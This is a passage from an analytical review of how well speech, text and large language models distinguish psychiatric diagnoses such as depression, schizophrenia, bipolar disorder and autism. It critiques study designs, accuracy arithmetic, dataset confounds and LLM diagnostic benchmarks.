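Research assistants transcribed the recordings, and the team removed the interviewers' speech and background noise. For the voice, the researchers tried several standard sets of acoustic measurements, as well as vectors from a network built to recognise individual speakers. For the transcripts, they tried simple measures such as sentence length and readability, and word counts that give less weight to words found in most transcripts. They also tried transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, on both voice and text.

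The researchers trained each kind of model on four tasks. Three were two-group tasks, in which the model had to tell people with one diagnosis from their matched controls. In the fourth, it had to choose among depression, schizophrenia, autism and no diagnosis. The test set had 36 people whom the models had not seen in training, six with each diagnosis and six matched controls for each diagnosis. The researchers tuned the models on a validation set of the same size.

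The table gives the range of F1 scores among the best models, from the abstract of the February 2023 preprint.

| Diagnosis | Patients | F1 against healthy controls | F1 when choosing among four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 46 | 0.54–0.75 | 0.35–0.44 |
| Major depression | 67 | 0.67–0.92 | 0.57–0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 106 | 0.71–0.83 | 0.15–0.66 |

Scores fell for every diagnosis, but least for depression. Macro F1 on the four-way task ranged from 0.38 to 0.52 in the abstract and up to 0.57 in the body of the preprint, which also includes a model that combines voice and text. A model that called everyone healthy would score 0.17. Lasse Hansen puts the loss of accuracy at about 30 per cent in Aarhus University's press release about the study, *Voice and speech patterns reveal psychiatric symptoms, but possibly not diagnoses*.

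The combined model used the prediction of whichever model, voice or text, was more confident. It scored 0.57, compared with 0.52 for the best voice model and 0.51 for the best text model. Hansen and colleagues conclude that voice and text contain complementary information, which seems likely, but these results are weak evidence for it. The team chose the two components by their scores on the test set, which favours the combination. On the validation set, the combined model scored 0.48, below the voice model's 0.50. Combining the best transformers brought no gain.

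Of the two best single models, the voice model labelled too many people healthy, while the text model diagnosed depression and schizophrenia too often and autism rarely. Signs shared between diagnoses should mainly lead to wrong diagnoses, so the voice model's typical error, missing the illness altogether, fits better with a weak signal. The errors had no clear relation to age, sex or severity, although with 36 people only a very strong pattern would have shown up.

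### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Hansen and colleagues suggest that their two-group models may have relied on signs of illness in general, or on signs that several conditions share. The fall in F1 on the four-way test is weaker support for this than it seems, because F1 also depends on the proportion of people who have the condition. That was six in 12 on each two-group test and six in 36 on the four-way test. A model that flagged everyone would score 0.67 on a two-group test and 0.29 on the four-way test.

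The groups are small enough to work out exact error counts from the best scores. An F1 of 0.83 for schizophrenia is possible only if the model recognised five of the six patients and wrongly flagged one of the six controls. If it flagged patients with depression or autism at the same rate as controls, it would wrongly flag five of the 30 participants without schizophrenia, and F1 would drop to 0.63. The next table repeats this calculation for all three diagnoses and compares the results with the best scores from the four-way task.

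| Diagnosis | Best F1 against healthy controls | The same error rates among 30 others | Best F1 when choosing among four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Major depression | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

In each row, the four-way score is slightly higher than expected from arithmetic alone. So the best scores drop no more than they would if shared signs did not make classification harder.

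This does not refute the idea, mainly because the four-way models had the other patients in their training data and could learn to tell them apart. The first and last columns also come from different models, each the best of about forty on a handful of people, which inflates the figures in both columns. Hansen and colleagues tested each two-group model only on its own diagnosis and its own controls. Running the schizophrenia model on the depressed and autistic patients would have shown directly how many of them it flags.

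Some models fell much further than the best ones. Between the two-group and four-way tasks, the schizophrenia score of ScandiBERT, a transformer trained on Scandinavian text, fell from 0.73 to 0.17, whereas arithmetic alone would have lowered it only to 0.53. The score of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, fell from 0.75 to 0 because it recognised none of the six patients with schizophrenia. It did slightly better on depression in the four-way task than in the two-group one. This could happen if the illnesses share signs and the model labelled anyone who sounded unwell as depressed, but the small amount of training data or chance could also explain it.

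Chance strongly affects all of these figures. Five patients out of six is a sensitivity of 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to over 99%. The autism result is weaker still, because the F1 of 0.75 means the best model flagged all six autistic people but also four of the six controls. Only 21 of the 46 autistic participants had transcripts, which would leave about nine for training the text models after six each went into the test and validation sets.

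### Three studies in one dataset

Each diagnostic group in the Danish data also came from its own study, done for another purpose. General practitioners referred the depressed patients, and the people with schizophrenia came from a clinic for young people in their first episode. The autistic participants reported their own diagnosis. Any difference between the studies can therefore help a model tell the diagnoses apart.

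Answer length was one such difference. Depressed participants used 29 words per animation on average, and their controls 35. In the schizophrenia study the figures were 43 and 49, and in the autism study 66 and 74. Answer length varied much more between studies than between patients and controls in the same study.

The preprint's appendix may show an example of this. One of the simplest text models received only the number of characters in a transcript. In the two-group task, it recognised no patients with depression, giving an F1 of 0. In the four-way task, its F1 for depression was 0.48, well above the 0.29 that flagging everyone would give. Most likely, short answers identified people from the depression study. This ruled out most of the other participants, though the model still had to separate patients from controls.

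This may be part of the reason depression held up so well, but other factors may also have contributed. The depressed patients were moderately to severely ill, and the study excluded people with any other psychiatric condition except an anxiety disorder, so they were relatively clear cases. They were also older than the other groups, 35 on average against 27 or 28, and three quarters of them were women. Hansen and colleagues themselves raise the possible effect of age, since slow speech, long pauses and simple sentences are typical of older adults as well as of people with schizophrenia.

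Recording conditions could matter as well. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on five collections of clinical speech, using the whole recording, the first second or only the silences. For one collection, of people who stutter, they predicted where the recording was made instead of a diagnosis, and a classifier got an F1 of 0.89 from the silences alone.

In Jouaiti and Ma's depression test, one type of model scored 0.74 whether it was given full recordings, only the first second, which usually contained no speech, or silence. A model that classified everyone as not depressed would score about 0.66 on the same measure, because three quarters of the people in the collection were not depressed, so the result is less striking than it looks. The safest conclusion is that the model got little from the speech that it could not get from the silence.

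To guard against this, the Danish team used tabletop microphones in quiet rooms in all three studies and filtered out background noise so that models could not use it to recognise a group. In Jouaiti and Ma's tests, however, filtering sometimes lowered the scores from silence and sometimes raised them, so it is not a dependable remedy.

Using data from separate studies probably made the four-way task easier than it would be in a real clinic, while the small training set made it harder than it had to be. We can't tell from these data which effect was larger. This is another reason not to read the 30 per cent as an estimate of how much performance drops in practice.

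### Trying the model on a different illness

The cleanest test of the shared-sign idea is to train a model on one illness and run it, unchanged, on people with another. Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026) did this in neurology in *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus*. They trained classifiers on Spanish, German and Czech recordings to separate people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people, then applied the classifiers to a separate German study that included 18 people with Parkinson's disease, 36 with dementia, and matched healthy controls for both.

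Kopar and colleagues tried 540 combinations of network, training data and speaking task, and only nine separated Parkinson's patients from their controls even moderately well in the new study. All nine gave people with dementia about the same probability of Parkinson's disease as people who had it. The best classifier trained on German recordings gave both patient groups significantly higher probabilities than their controls, but it could not tell the two patient groups apart.

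This result from real recordings matches the pattern in the two-sign calculation, but it is fragile. The nine combinations are less than 2% of the total, so some may have passed by chance, and even the best had a balanced accuracy of only 0.67. With 18 Parkinson's patients, the study could easily have missed a modest difference from dementia. Kopar and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their finding as an absence of evidence that the classifiers are specific to Parkinson's disease. Dementia and Parkinson's disease also overlap more than some psychiatric conditions do, because Parkinson's often impairs thinking too.

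### Depression on Twitter

Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, ran a similar test on mental health. They recruited 1,006 Twitter users, who filled in questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health and let the researchers analyse their tweets from the past year. Because everyone answered every questionnaire, the researchers did not need to assign each person a single diagnosis.

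Software counted how often words from fixed categories, such as negative emotions or first-person pronouns, appeared in each person's tweets. The researchers trained a model to predict depression scores from these counts in 70% of the participants and tested it on the other 30%. It explained 2.5% of the variation in depression scores, a correlation of 0.16. At that correlation, if two people were picked at random, the one with the higher predicted score would have the higher depression score about 55% of the time. Age and gender alone predicted slightly better than the tweets, and all three together explained 4.5% of the variation.

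Kelley and colleagues then used the same model, without retraining it, to predict the other eight scores.

| Questionnaire | Variation explained by the depression model |
|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety | 4.1% |
| Schizotypy (mild traits resembling schizophrenia) | 3.5% |
| Depression | 2.5% |
| Social anxiety | 2.5% |
| Eating disorders | 1.1% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 1.1% |
| Apathy | 0.8% |

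A model built for depression predicted anxiety and schizotypy at least as well as it predicted depression. It had no predictive value for alcohol abuse or impulsivity.

Some of this could be because depressed people are often anxious, so a model that detected only depression would still predict anxiety to some extent. Kelley and colleagues cite an estimate that people with major depression are 8.2 times as likely as others to have generalised anxiety disorder. However, if the tweets were informative about anxiety only through depression, the model should predict anxiety less well than depression, because the two scores are not perfectly correlated. Instead, it predicted anxiety better, with a correlation of 0.21 compared with 0.16 for depression. The test group had only about 300 people, so this difference could be chance, but the results give no evidence of a signal specific to depression.

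The study has limited relevance to clinical models because its participants answered questionnaires instead of seeing a clinician, and few of them may have been severely ill. Twitter is also a poor source of most people's speech. Even in the quarter of participants with the most tweets, the model explained 4.3% of the variance. Kelley and colleagues therefore doubt that more text of this kind would make the model clinically useful, although they think private messages might be better.

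The team also tried defining depression by what people write about it, a shortcut that many online studies take. They labelled participants as depressed if their tweets contained certain keywords, and trained a model to predict that label from the same tweets. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 57% for a model trained to predict whether people's questionnaire scores passed the usual cut-off for depression. Only half of the people labelled by keyword passed that cut-off. High accuracy in studies of self-declared patients may therefore reflect who discusses depression more than who has it.

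In a final analysis, Kelley and colleagues looked for language specific to one kind of problem. They combined the questionnaires into three broader dimensions: anxious depression, compulsivity and intrusive thoughts, and social withdrawal. Of the 20 word categories most useful for predicting each dimension, fewer than 45% were unique to it. After the researchers removed what each dimension shared with the other two and retrained the models, at least 80% were unique.

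Many studies have found that depressed people use "I" and "me" more than healthy people do, and psychologists usually explain this by self-focused attention. But once the overlap between psychiatric problems was removed, these pronouns were most closely associated with compulsivity and intrusive thoughts, and anger words with anxious depression. A study that compared depressed people with healthy volunteers could not have found this, because it would not have measured the other problems. The specific word categories may still be too weak to be useful, since the tweets predicted little to begin with.

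## Speech models trained on several diagnoses

If a two-group model flags the wrong patients because its training data included none like them, the obvious remedy is to add such patients. Researchers have done this in several ways, but a study that covers three or four diagnoses can still leave the clinician's question unanswered, depending largely on which outputs the model can produce.

### Four ways to set the task

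A woman who has been depressed for two months might have heard a voice calling her worthless for the past three weeks. Under the DSM-5, she has major depression with psychotic features if she hears the voice only while depressed. Schizoaffective disorder is more likely if she has also had delusions or hallucinations for at least two weeks without a mood episode. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are possible too.

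A one-against-one model must choose between two diagnoses, such as schizophrenia and depression, even if the patient has both or neither. Researchers can train a model for every pair and choose the diagnosis predicted most often, but ten diagnoses need 45 models, and most of those would compare two conditions the patient does not have.

A one-against-all model separates one group from everybody else, healthy or ill. Its output for this woman depends on which group the researchers put patients like her in. *Who does what to whom?* compared 81 people with psychotic disorders with a mixed group of 87 people with other psychiatric conditions and 37 healthy volunteers. The researchers counted 12 patients with mood disorders and psychotic features as psychotic, which suited a study of psychosis in general. In a study of schizophrenia, the same 12 would have belonged in the comparison group.

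A multi-class model picks one answer from three or more. It usually gives each option a score, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the woman scores 3 for depression, 3 for schizophrenia, and 0 for both bipolar disorder and no diagnosis. The powers are 20.1, 20.1, 1 and 1, so depression and schizophrenia each get a probability of 0.48. Suppose another patient certainly has only one of these two illnesses, but his speech gives no clue which. He would also get 0.48 for each, so the probabilities cannot distinguish having both illnesses from having one or the other.

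A multi-label model treats each condition as a separate yes-or-no question. The usual formula turns a score s into the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 3 becomes 0.95. The woman could get 0.95 for depression and 0.95 for psychosis, while the second patient would get about 0.5 for each.

Of the four, the multi-class task looks most like differential diagnosis, because the clinician also starts with a list of candidate conditions. But it assumes that exactly one of them is right, so it gives an incomplete answer for any patient with two. Adding a class for each combination works for psychotic depression, which the DSM already recognises, but ten conditions allow 1,024 combinations, and most would have hardly any patients. The multi-label task can assign several diagnoses at once, including pairs that the DSM rules out. The DSM does not allow major depressive disorder and bipolar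 disorder in the same person, since a manic episode changes the diagnosis from the first to the second. A model for a clinic would have to choose one answer among diagnoses that the DSM treats as mutually exclusive and allow several elsewhere.

Multi-label training also requires researchers to assess every participant for every condition, which few do. One study in the review by Lombardo and colleagues came close, using conversations with 256 people. Of these, 47 had depression and 205 did not, while 88 had post-traumatic stress disorder and 165 did not. Each pair of figures adds up to about 250, so the researchers evidently assessed nearly all of them for both conditions. Speakers with either condition used a narrower range of frequencies in their vowels, which is another sign the two conditions share.

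### Online recordings from 1,140 people

The largest attempt to cover several diagnoses comes from Julianna Olah, Sunny Tang and colleagues, who published it in *Translational Psychiatry* in 2025. The Brain & Behavior Research Foundation, a charity that had given Tang a grant, describes it in BBRF's *With 5 Minutes of Recorded Speech, Machine Learning Attempts to Distinguish Psychosis-Related* (2025). Like Rocca and colleagues, Olah and colleagues object that two-group studies do not match what clinicians do. They recruited five groups:

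| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Schizophrenia-spectrum disorders | 84 |
| Bipolar disorder | 227 |
| Major depression | 156 |
| Subclinical psychotic experiences | 343 |
| Healthy controls | 330 |

People in the subclinical group seemed vulnerable to psychosis but did not meet the criteria for a psychotic disorder. Participants had a week to complete five speaking tasks on a website. They recalled a dream, described eight pictures, talked about neutral topics such as their favourite food, and read aloud one neutral and three emotional texts. Software transcribed the recordings and measured the wording, the grammar and 116 features of the sound. Tasks in which people chose their own words were more informative than reading aloud, and longer recordings did not always help.

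The study is best known for an accuracy of 86% from five minutes of speech, which the model reached in two different comparisons. In the first, it separated 330 healthy controls from 311 people with either a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder or bipolar disorder. Although the patient group included two diagnoses, this was still a comparison of illness with health, and always guessing "healthy" would have been right 51% of the time. In the second, the model distinguished among healthy controls, patients with either disorder, and people with subclinical experiences. The largest of these groups makes up 35% of the total, so 86% is a much better result here than in the first comparison.

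Neither figure includes the 156 people with depression or shows how often the model confused schizophrenia with bipolar disorder. If the second comparison put patients with these two diagnoses in a single group, it did not test whether the model could tell them apart. BBRF reports that speech could also distinguish depression from bipolar disorder and from psychotic conditions, but gives no accuracy figure.

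It is odd that accuracy stayed at 86% when the task became harder. The reason could be how accuracy was calculated, which is worth checking in any multi-class study. Some researchers turn each group into a yes-or-no question and average the accuracy over the questions, instead of counting how many people the model puts in the right group. If there are four groups and the model labels a patient with schizophrenia as bipolar, that patient counts as an error on two questions and as correct on the other two. A model that puts only 72% of people in the right group then has an average accuracy of 86%.

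The diagnoses are probably less reliable than those in the clinical studies. BBRF mentions no diagnostic interview, and participants recorded themselves at home, so the diagnoses most likely came from their own reports. Everyone also filled in two questionnaires, one about early signs of psychosis and one about depression. Healthy controls had to score low on both, so this group, too, left out people with mild symptoms. Including a subclinical group was an improvement, because it comes closer than any other group in this literature to patients without a diagnosis. However, the study didn't account for comorbidity. The five groups add up to exactly 1,140, so each participant belonged to only one, although some of the people with schizophrenia must also have been depressed.

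Olah is a co-founder and officer of Psyrin, a company that develops digital markers for serious mental illness. Tang is one of its scientific advisers, and other members of the team also have links to it. The team therefore has an interest in a good result, and it has not yet shown that the model works on outside data. It calls for tests of the model's accuracy in practice and has begun work in several US clinics.

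### Schizophrenia against other diagnoses

In Germany, Hiß, Krajewski and colleagues (2025) recorded 47 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, 62 with major depression and 41 healthy controls during an interview, a reading task and an empathy task. In *Detection of schizophrenia spectrum disorder and major depression disorder using automated speech*, they used a random forest and a standard set of acoustic measures to classify each person into one of the three groups. De Boer and colleagues used essentially the same method to reach 86% in their Dutch comparison of people with schizophrenia and healthy people.

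The best accuracy was 57%, from a one-minute task that used a video. Hiß and colleagues compare it with a chance level of 33% and call it good to high. That seems generous, because always guessing depression would be right 41% of the time. The German model was wrong 43% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing depression, so it avoided about a quarter of the errors that guessing would make. By the same measure, the Dutch model avoided nearly three quarters.

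Berardi, Brosch and colleagues (2023), in *Relative importance of speech and voice features in the classification of schizophrenia*, analysed picture descriptions by 20 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, 20 with depression and 20 healthy controls. They trained a separate model for each pair of groups. The models distinguished schizophrenia from healthy controls with 95% accuracy, depression from healthy controls with 92% and schizophrenia from depression with 93%. The most useful measures were the coordination of the movements that form speech, the number of pauses per minute and the variability of the speech.

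The two studies used different tasks, but that explains little of the gap in accuracy. If the three pairwise models voted on a person with schizophrenia, they would choose correctly when both models that involve schizophrenia were right. If their errors were independent, this would happen about 88% of the time (0.95 × 0.93), and the average for all three groups would be about 87%. By the same calculation, a three-way accuracy of 57% corresponds to only about 75% on each pair. Either Berardi's features are much better than the standard set, which is possible because the team added measures from research on voice disorders, or the high accuracies are partly due to the small sample. Each person contributed four recordings, and the 93% can be trusted only if all four were always kept together in either the training data or the test data, because a model could otherwise score well by recognising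 voices.

*Towards Intelligent Clinically-Informed Language Analyses of People with Bipolar Disorder and Schizophrenia* (Aich, Quynh and colleagues, 2022) uses transcripts instead of sound. The data come from three US projects with 644 participants. Researchers and clinicians made the diagnoses using DSM criteria. Each participant acted out two short scenes with an interviewer, first meeting a new neighbour and then complaining to a landlord about an unrepaired leak. The team selected 100 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, 100 with bipolar disorder and 100 healthy controls, and extracted more than 100 features, such as emotional words, vocabulary variety and the length of each turn. They also used one-against-one models.

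A random forest distinguished schizophrenia from bipolar disorder with an accuracy of 96% in the first scene and 92% in the second. The 96% is the highest accuracy for any two psychiatric diagnoses in this group of studies, but there are reasons to doubt both figures. In the landlord scene, the same method distinguished schizophrenia from health with an accuracy of only 70%, the reverse of what one would expect if bipolar speech lies between schizophrenic and healthy speech. Aich and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.93 for that comparison. With 50 test transcripts, 70% accuracy means 15 errors and an F1 of at most 0.82, so one of the two numbers must be wrong or come from a different run. The three projects may also have recruited different mixes of patients, in which case some features could reflect the project rather than the diagnosis, as answer length probably did in the Danish data.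 Aich and colleagues present the classification only as evidence that the data contain a signal, and they reject any use of the data to build automatic diagnostic tools.

### Bipolar disorder when the patient is not manic

Clinicians need to know whether a depressed patient has bipolar disorder or unipolar depression, meaning depression without mania. *Machine Learning Classification of Bipolar Disorder Across Mood States Using Natural Language* (Yamaguchi, Kano and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 77% of bipolar patients are first diagnosed with unipolar depression, and that the right diagnosis takes about six years. In the meantime they may get antidepressants alone, which can bring on mania.

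In *Speech analysis for differentiating bipolar disorder and major depressive disorder*, Lai and colleagues recorded 41 patients with bipolar disorder and 150 with major depressive disorder at a Taiwanese medical centre. All were in remission, and each talked for a minute about their recent mood and life. The researchers trained eight kinds of classifier on 118 variables to tell the two groups apart. A random forest did best, with an AUC of 0.807.

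The random forest found only 27.5% of the bipolar patients, about two of the eight in the test set. Its accuracy was 77%, while labeling every patient unipolar would have scored about 79%. Another classifier found 44% of the bipolar patients at an accuracy of 78%. An AUC above 0.8 with low sensitivity can mean that the classification threshold is too high. Lowering it would identify more bipolar patients but also produce more false alarms, and eight bipolar patients are too few to determine where to set it.

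It is also unclear how much of the AUC comes from speech. The variables included ten facts about the patient's background, among them previous psychiatric admissions, which 51% of the bipolar patients and 25% of the unipolar patients had. The two best classifiers also relied heavily on recording loudness, and the unipolar patients' recordings were nearly four times as loud by one measure. Lai and colleagues suggest that bipolar patients speak in a flatter way even when well. But loudness also depends on how far the speaker sits from the microphone, so Yamaguchi and colleagues removed 2,900 measures affected by volume before training their models.

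Other attempts at the same comparison have mostly done worse. Lai and colleagues cite a study of everyday phone calls with an AUC of 0.58, and 0.43 when it compared patients in remission. The review by Zaher and colleagues also lists a study with an accuracy of 73%, which included 15 bipolar patients and scored 20 out of 100 on the reviewers' quality scale.

A speech recording may not contain the information needed to tell bipolar disorder from unipolar depression. The DSM separates them by whether the patient has ever had an episode of mania or its milder form, hypomania. That episode may have happened years ago, so a psychiatrist asks the patient and the family about it. A model given one minute of speech from a patient in remission can tell the two disorders apart only if the illness leaves a lasting trace in the voice.

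The Japanese study by Yamaguchi and colleagues gives some support for such a trace. The team recorded 61 bipolar patients and 99 healthy controls in 30- to 60-minute interviews over up to five visits. Patients in remission were at least as easy to tell from healthy controls (AUC 0.874) as depressed patients were (0.805), so the model cannot have relied only on current mood. Acoustic features alone distinguished bipolar patients from controls with an AUC of 0.910, compared with 0.651 for wording alone, and adding wording to the acoustic features made no real difference.

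However, the trace might come from treatment. Every patient took medication, and 72% took antipsychotics. Yamaguchi and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of medication from those of the illness in patients in remission. The study also had no group with recurrent unipolar depression, so it is not known whether these patients have the same trace.

The model could tell apart only one pair of mood states, depression and remission, with an AUC of 0.760. The AUC was 0.601 for manic or mixed states against remission and 0.569 for manic or mixed states against depression. In the last comparison, the model classified 23 of 42 people correctly, whereas always answering "depression" would have been correct for 27. The poor results for mania are surprising, since pressured speech is part of its definition. But many of the 20 patients in the manic group also had symptoms of depression, and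 the cut-off for mania was low enough to include very mild symptoms.

The study belongs to a larger project that also recruits people with depression, schizophrenia, anxiety disorders and dementia. It excluded bipolar patients who also had any of these diagnoses, to keep the groups distinct. The project therefore already has recordings, made under one protocol, that could support a true multi-class test, but a multi-label test would need the patients the study excluded.

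### One model for conditions it was not trained on

All the models described so far need examples of each diagnosis. Callyope, a company in Paris, has tried to avoid this. In *Universal speech foundation model for psychiatric assessment*, Ando, Crabeil and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 3,415 hours of speech from more than 13,000 people, paired with clinical descriptions of their mental state. Such models turn recordings and descriptions into vectors, and training moves matching pairs closer together and mismatched pairs apart. To test for a condition, the researchers compare a new recording with descriptions such as "depressed" and "healthy" and choose the closer one. They can test for a condition they have few recordings of by writing a description of it, and they can check one person for several conditions in turn, which makes this the closest to a multi-label model among these studies.

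Without training on the specific condition, the model's balanced accuracy was 51%. Ando and colleagues call this a 70% improvement on existing methods, which puts those at about 30%. Guessing would score 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the average must include questions with more than two answers, and the 51% is hard to judge without knowing how many. For depression, they report 93% in Italian psychiatric patients, 83% in Chinese patients and 70% for moderate to severe symptoms on a questionnaire. These higher figures may come from a second mode of testing, with ordinary training on labelled patients.

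Ando and colleagues report that their model remained accurate in languages and patient groups that were new to it, a result not reported in any other study described here. All four researchers are employees and shareholders of Callyope, and their report is a short conference abstract. It gives results for depression, but none for distinguishing depression from another diagnosis. A model that can distinguish depressed from healthy speakers in several languages may still classify a patient with schizophrenia as depressed.

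*Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results for new languages. The benchmark covers Alzheimer's disease, depression and autism in 13 datasets and five languages. Models did well on a new dataset when the language and speaking task stayed the same, and noticeably worse when these changed. Dong and colleagues say that the overlap between the three conditions complicates differential diagnosis, but they too test for each condition separately.

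### Which pairs separate

| Comparison | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia against bipolar disorder | 92–96% accuracy | Aich and colleagues |
| Schizophrenia against depression | 93% accuracy | Berardi and colleagues |
| Schizophrenia, depression or healthy | 57% accuracy | Hiß and colleagues |
| Bipolar against unipolar depression, in remission | AUC 0.81, but 28% of bipolar patients found | Lai and colleagues |
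| Depression against remission, within bipolar disorder | AUC 0.76 | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| Depression against manic or mixed states, within bipolar disorder | AUC 0.57 | Yamaguchi and colleagues |

Models seem to distinguish schizophrenia from mood disorders fairly well, at least when choosing between only two diagnoses, but they distinguish bipolar from unipolar depression poorly. The vocal-biomarker comparison in the previous section found the same pattern. This makes sense if speech mainly reflects current symptoms, which often differ between schizophrenia and depression but are often similar in bipolar and unipolar depression. Unfortunately, the models are weakest at a distinction that clinicians also often get wrong.

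Even the good result for schizophrenia may reflect severity rather than diagnosis. If bipolar speech lies between healthy and schizophrenic speech on a "ladder of severity", as Zaher and colleagues suggest, a model might separate the diagnoses by how ill people sound. It would then mistake a severely depressed patient for one with schizophrenia. Researchers could test this by matching the groups on how badly the illness affects daily life, or by checking whether the errors fall on the most severely depressed patients.

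Most of these models have never been tested on data from another clinic, and none of the studies reports how well its model worked for people with two diagnoses. Of the 43 studies of bipolar speech that Zaher and colleagues reviewed, 18 included healthy controls, 13 a schizophrenia group and 12 a depression group. None compared bipolar disorder with ADHD, post-traumatic stress disorder, borderline personality disorder or mood problems caused by drugs, which are common alternative diagnoses and may well occur alongside it.

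## Large language models that choose among many diagnoses

The speech models in the previous section could choose only among the few diagnoses in their training data. A general-purpose large language model has no such limit, because its training text includes a great deal about psychiatry. In zero-shot use, a researcher gives the model a description of a patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis without showing it any labelled patients. The model may name any disorder in the diagnostic manual, several of them, or none.

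A large language model that chooses among many diagnoses avoids one cause of the mismatch with clinical needs, because it was not trained to separate a single illness from health. Whether it avoids the other causes depends on how well it tells similar disorders apart, which patients researchers test it on, and who wrote the text it is given.

*Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (Kim, Imieye and Yin, 2025) tested whether GPT-5.5 could separate posts labelled as depressive from ordinary posts, in which people confessed to embarrassing mistakes or asked whether they had behaved badly. The model was right about 98% of the time. When it had to choose between depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), its accuracy fell to 89%. The error rate rose about fivefold, but the model still did far better than the speech models did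 with three or four groups. However, these labels are not clinical diagnoses, and people who post about their anxiety may well use the word, which could make the categories easier to tell apart.

### Clear cases and overlapping ones

Song, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the harder skill directly in *MentalBench*. With psychiatric experts, they turned the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into linked rules, including those that separate similar disorders, such as the two-week rule that separates schizoaffective disorder from psychotic depression. Language models then used these rules to write 24,750 invented cases, each with four possible answers.

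There are four kinds of cases. Some are clinical summaries that contain everything needed for one diagnosis, and some are a patient's own fragmentary account with only the minimum evidence. The other two kinds describe symptoms that two disorders share. The "resolved" cases also include the detail that rules out one disorder, while the "unresolved" cases omit it, so the correct answer is both.

| Kind of case | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
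|---|---|---|---|
| Complete clinical summary | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Patient's own incomplete account | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Overlapping disorders, resolved | 70% | 75% | 60% |
| Overlapping disorders, unresolved | 22% | 15% | 35% |

The models had to pick one answer for the first two kinds of case. For the overlapping cases they could pick one or more, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole set was right. All the models did well on the resolved cases when told that exactly one answer was correct, so their main difficulty was deciding how many diagnoses to give. Song and colleagues call this a failure of calibration, by which they mean how readily a model commits to one diagnosis, not how accurate its probabilities are.

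A model could get scores like these without considering the evidence when it decides how many answers to give. Suppose it gives two answers in a fixed share of cases, whatever the evidence, and one answer in the rest. It can be right on at most that share of the unresolved cases, which need two answers, and on at most the remaining share of the resolved cases, which need one, so its two scores add up to no more than 100%. None of the 22 models exceeds that total. The sum is 93% for GPT-5.1, 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models may have adjusted the number of answers to the evidence, since other mistakes also lower the total, but the scores are not evidence that they did. The commercial models usually gave one answer, while many smaller open models gave too many. Qwen 3 8B, for example, got 55% of the unresolved cases right and 3% of the resolved ones.

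The wording of the instruction partly explains the low scores on unresolved cases. A model told to "choose one or more" diagnoses might reasonably take this to mean the conditions the patient has. If the evidence fits either schizoaffective disorder or psychotic depression, the patient doesn't have both. A psychiatrist would say that the diagnosis is still open and ask another question, but the test didn't allow that answer. The resolved cases are better evidence of a weakness in the models, because the text contains the information needed for the diagnosis. In these cases, the models often confused major depression with adjustment disorder and bipolar disorder, and mixed up schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder with psychotic features. Speech models also struggled to tell bipolar from unipolar depression, but a minute of speech may not contain enough information to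 distinguish them.

### Textbook cases with more than one diagnosis

*Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, University of California, San Francisco, 2026) tests models on 106 cases from a teaching book that accompanies the DSM. Unlike most tests in this field, it includes comorbidity. About 40% of the cases have two or more diagnoses, and the average is 1.5 per case.

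The researchers compared two ordinary models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with two "reasoning" models, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. They also tried a self-check, in which the model listed its diagnoses and then, in a separate prompt for each pair, judged whether the patient needed both diagnoses or whether one was better explained by the other. This check could only shorten the list.

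The models' sensitivity, the share of the book's diagnoses they found, ranged from 73% to 82%. Their positive predictive value varied more, from 53% to 78%. Reasoning and self-checking both raised positive predictive value significantly, but neither significantly affected sensitivity. Sarma and colleagues consider o3-pro with the self-check the best combination, at 78% on both measures.

The self-check seems to mainly help models that overdiagnose. GPT-4.1 listed 233 diagnoses where the book has 163, and the self-check removed 41 of them, of which only five were correct. o3-pro, the better model, listed 183, and the self-check removed nine correct diagnoses and eight incorrect ones.

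Only one of the 106 cases in the book has no diagnosis, and every model gave that person at least one. A single case proves little about whether the models can correctly give no diagnosis.

The models may have seen the textbook cases in training, which would make the task easier. Sarma and colleagues checked this by giving each model the start of a case and asking it to continue, and no model reproduced a sentence exactly. That makes word-for-word memorization unlikely, though a model could still have learned the gist. Textbook cases are also easier because a teacher wrote each one to illustrate a diagnosis, so nearly every detail matters and the irrelevant parts of a clinical conversation have already been left out.

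Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders*, used even shorter texts, 35 exam questions of 25 to 200 words each. They asked ChatGPT-4o and three people with clinical training for ten possible diagnoses per question. ChatGPT-4o did better than the clinicians when the correct diagnosis could appear anywhere in the list. When only the first diagnosis counted, its accuracy fell by 69 percentage points and theirs by 26, which left the clinicians slightly ahead. Part of the fall may come from the order of the list, because the prompt requested the "top ten potential diagnoses" without clearly specifying that the most likely should come first. Still, a clinician given ten possibilities that include the right one has to do most of the differential diagnosis.

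### Hospital records

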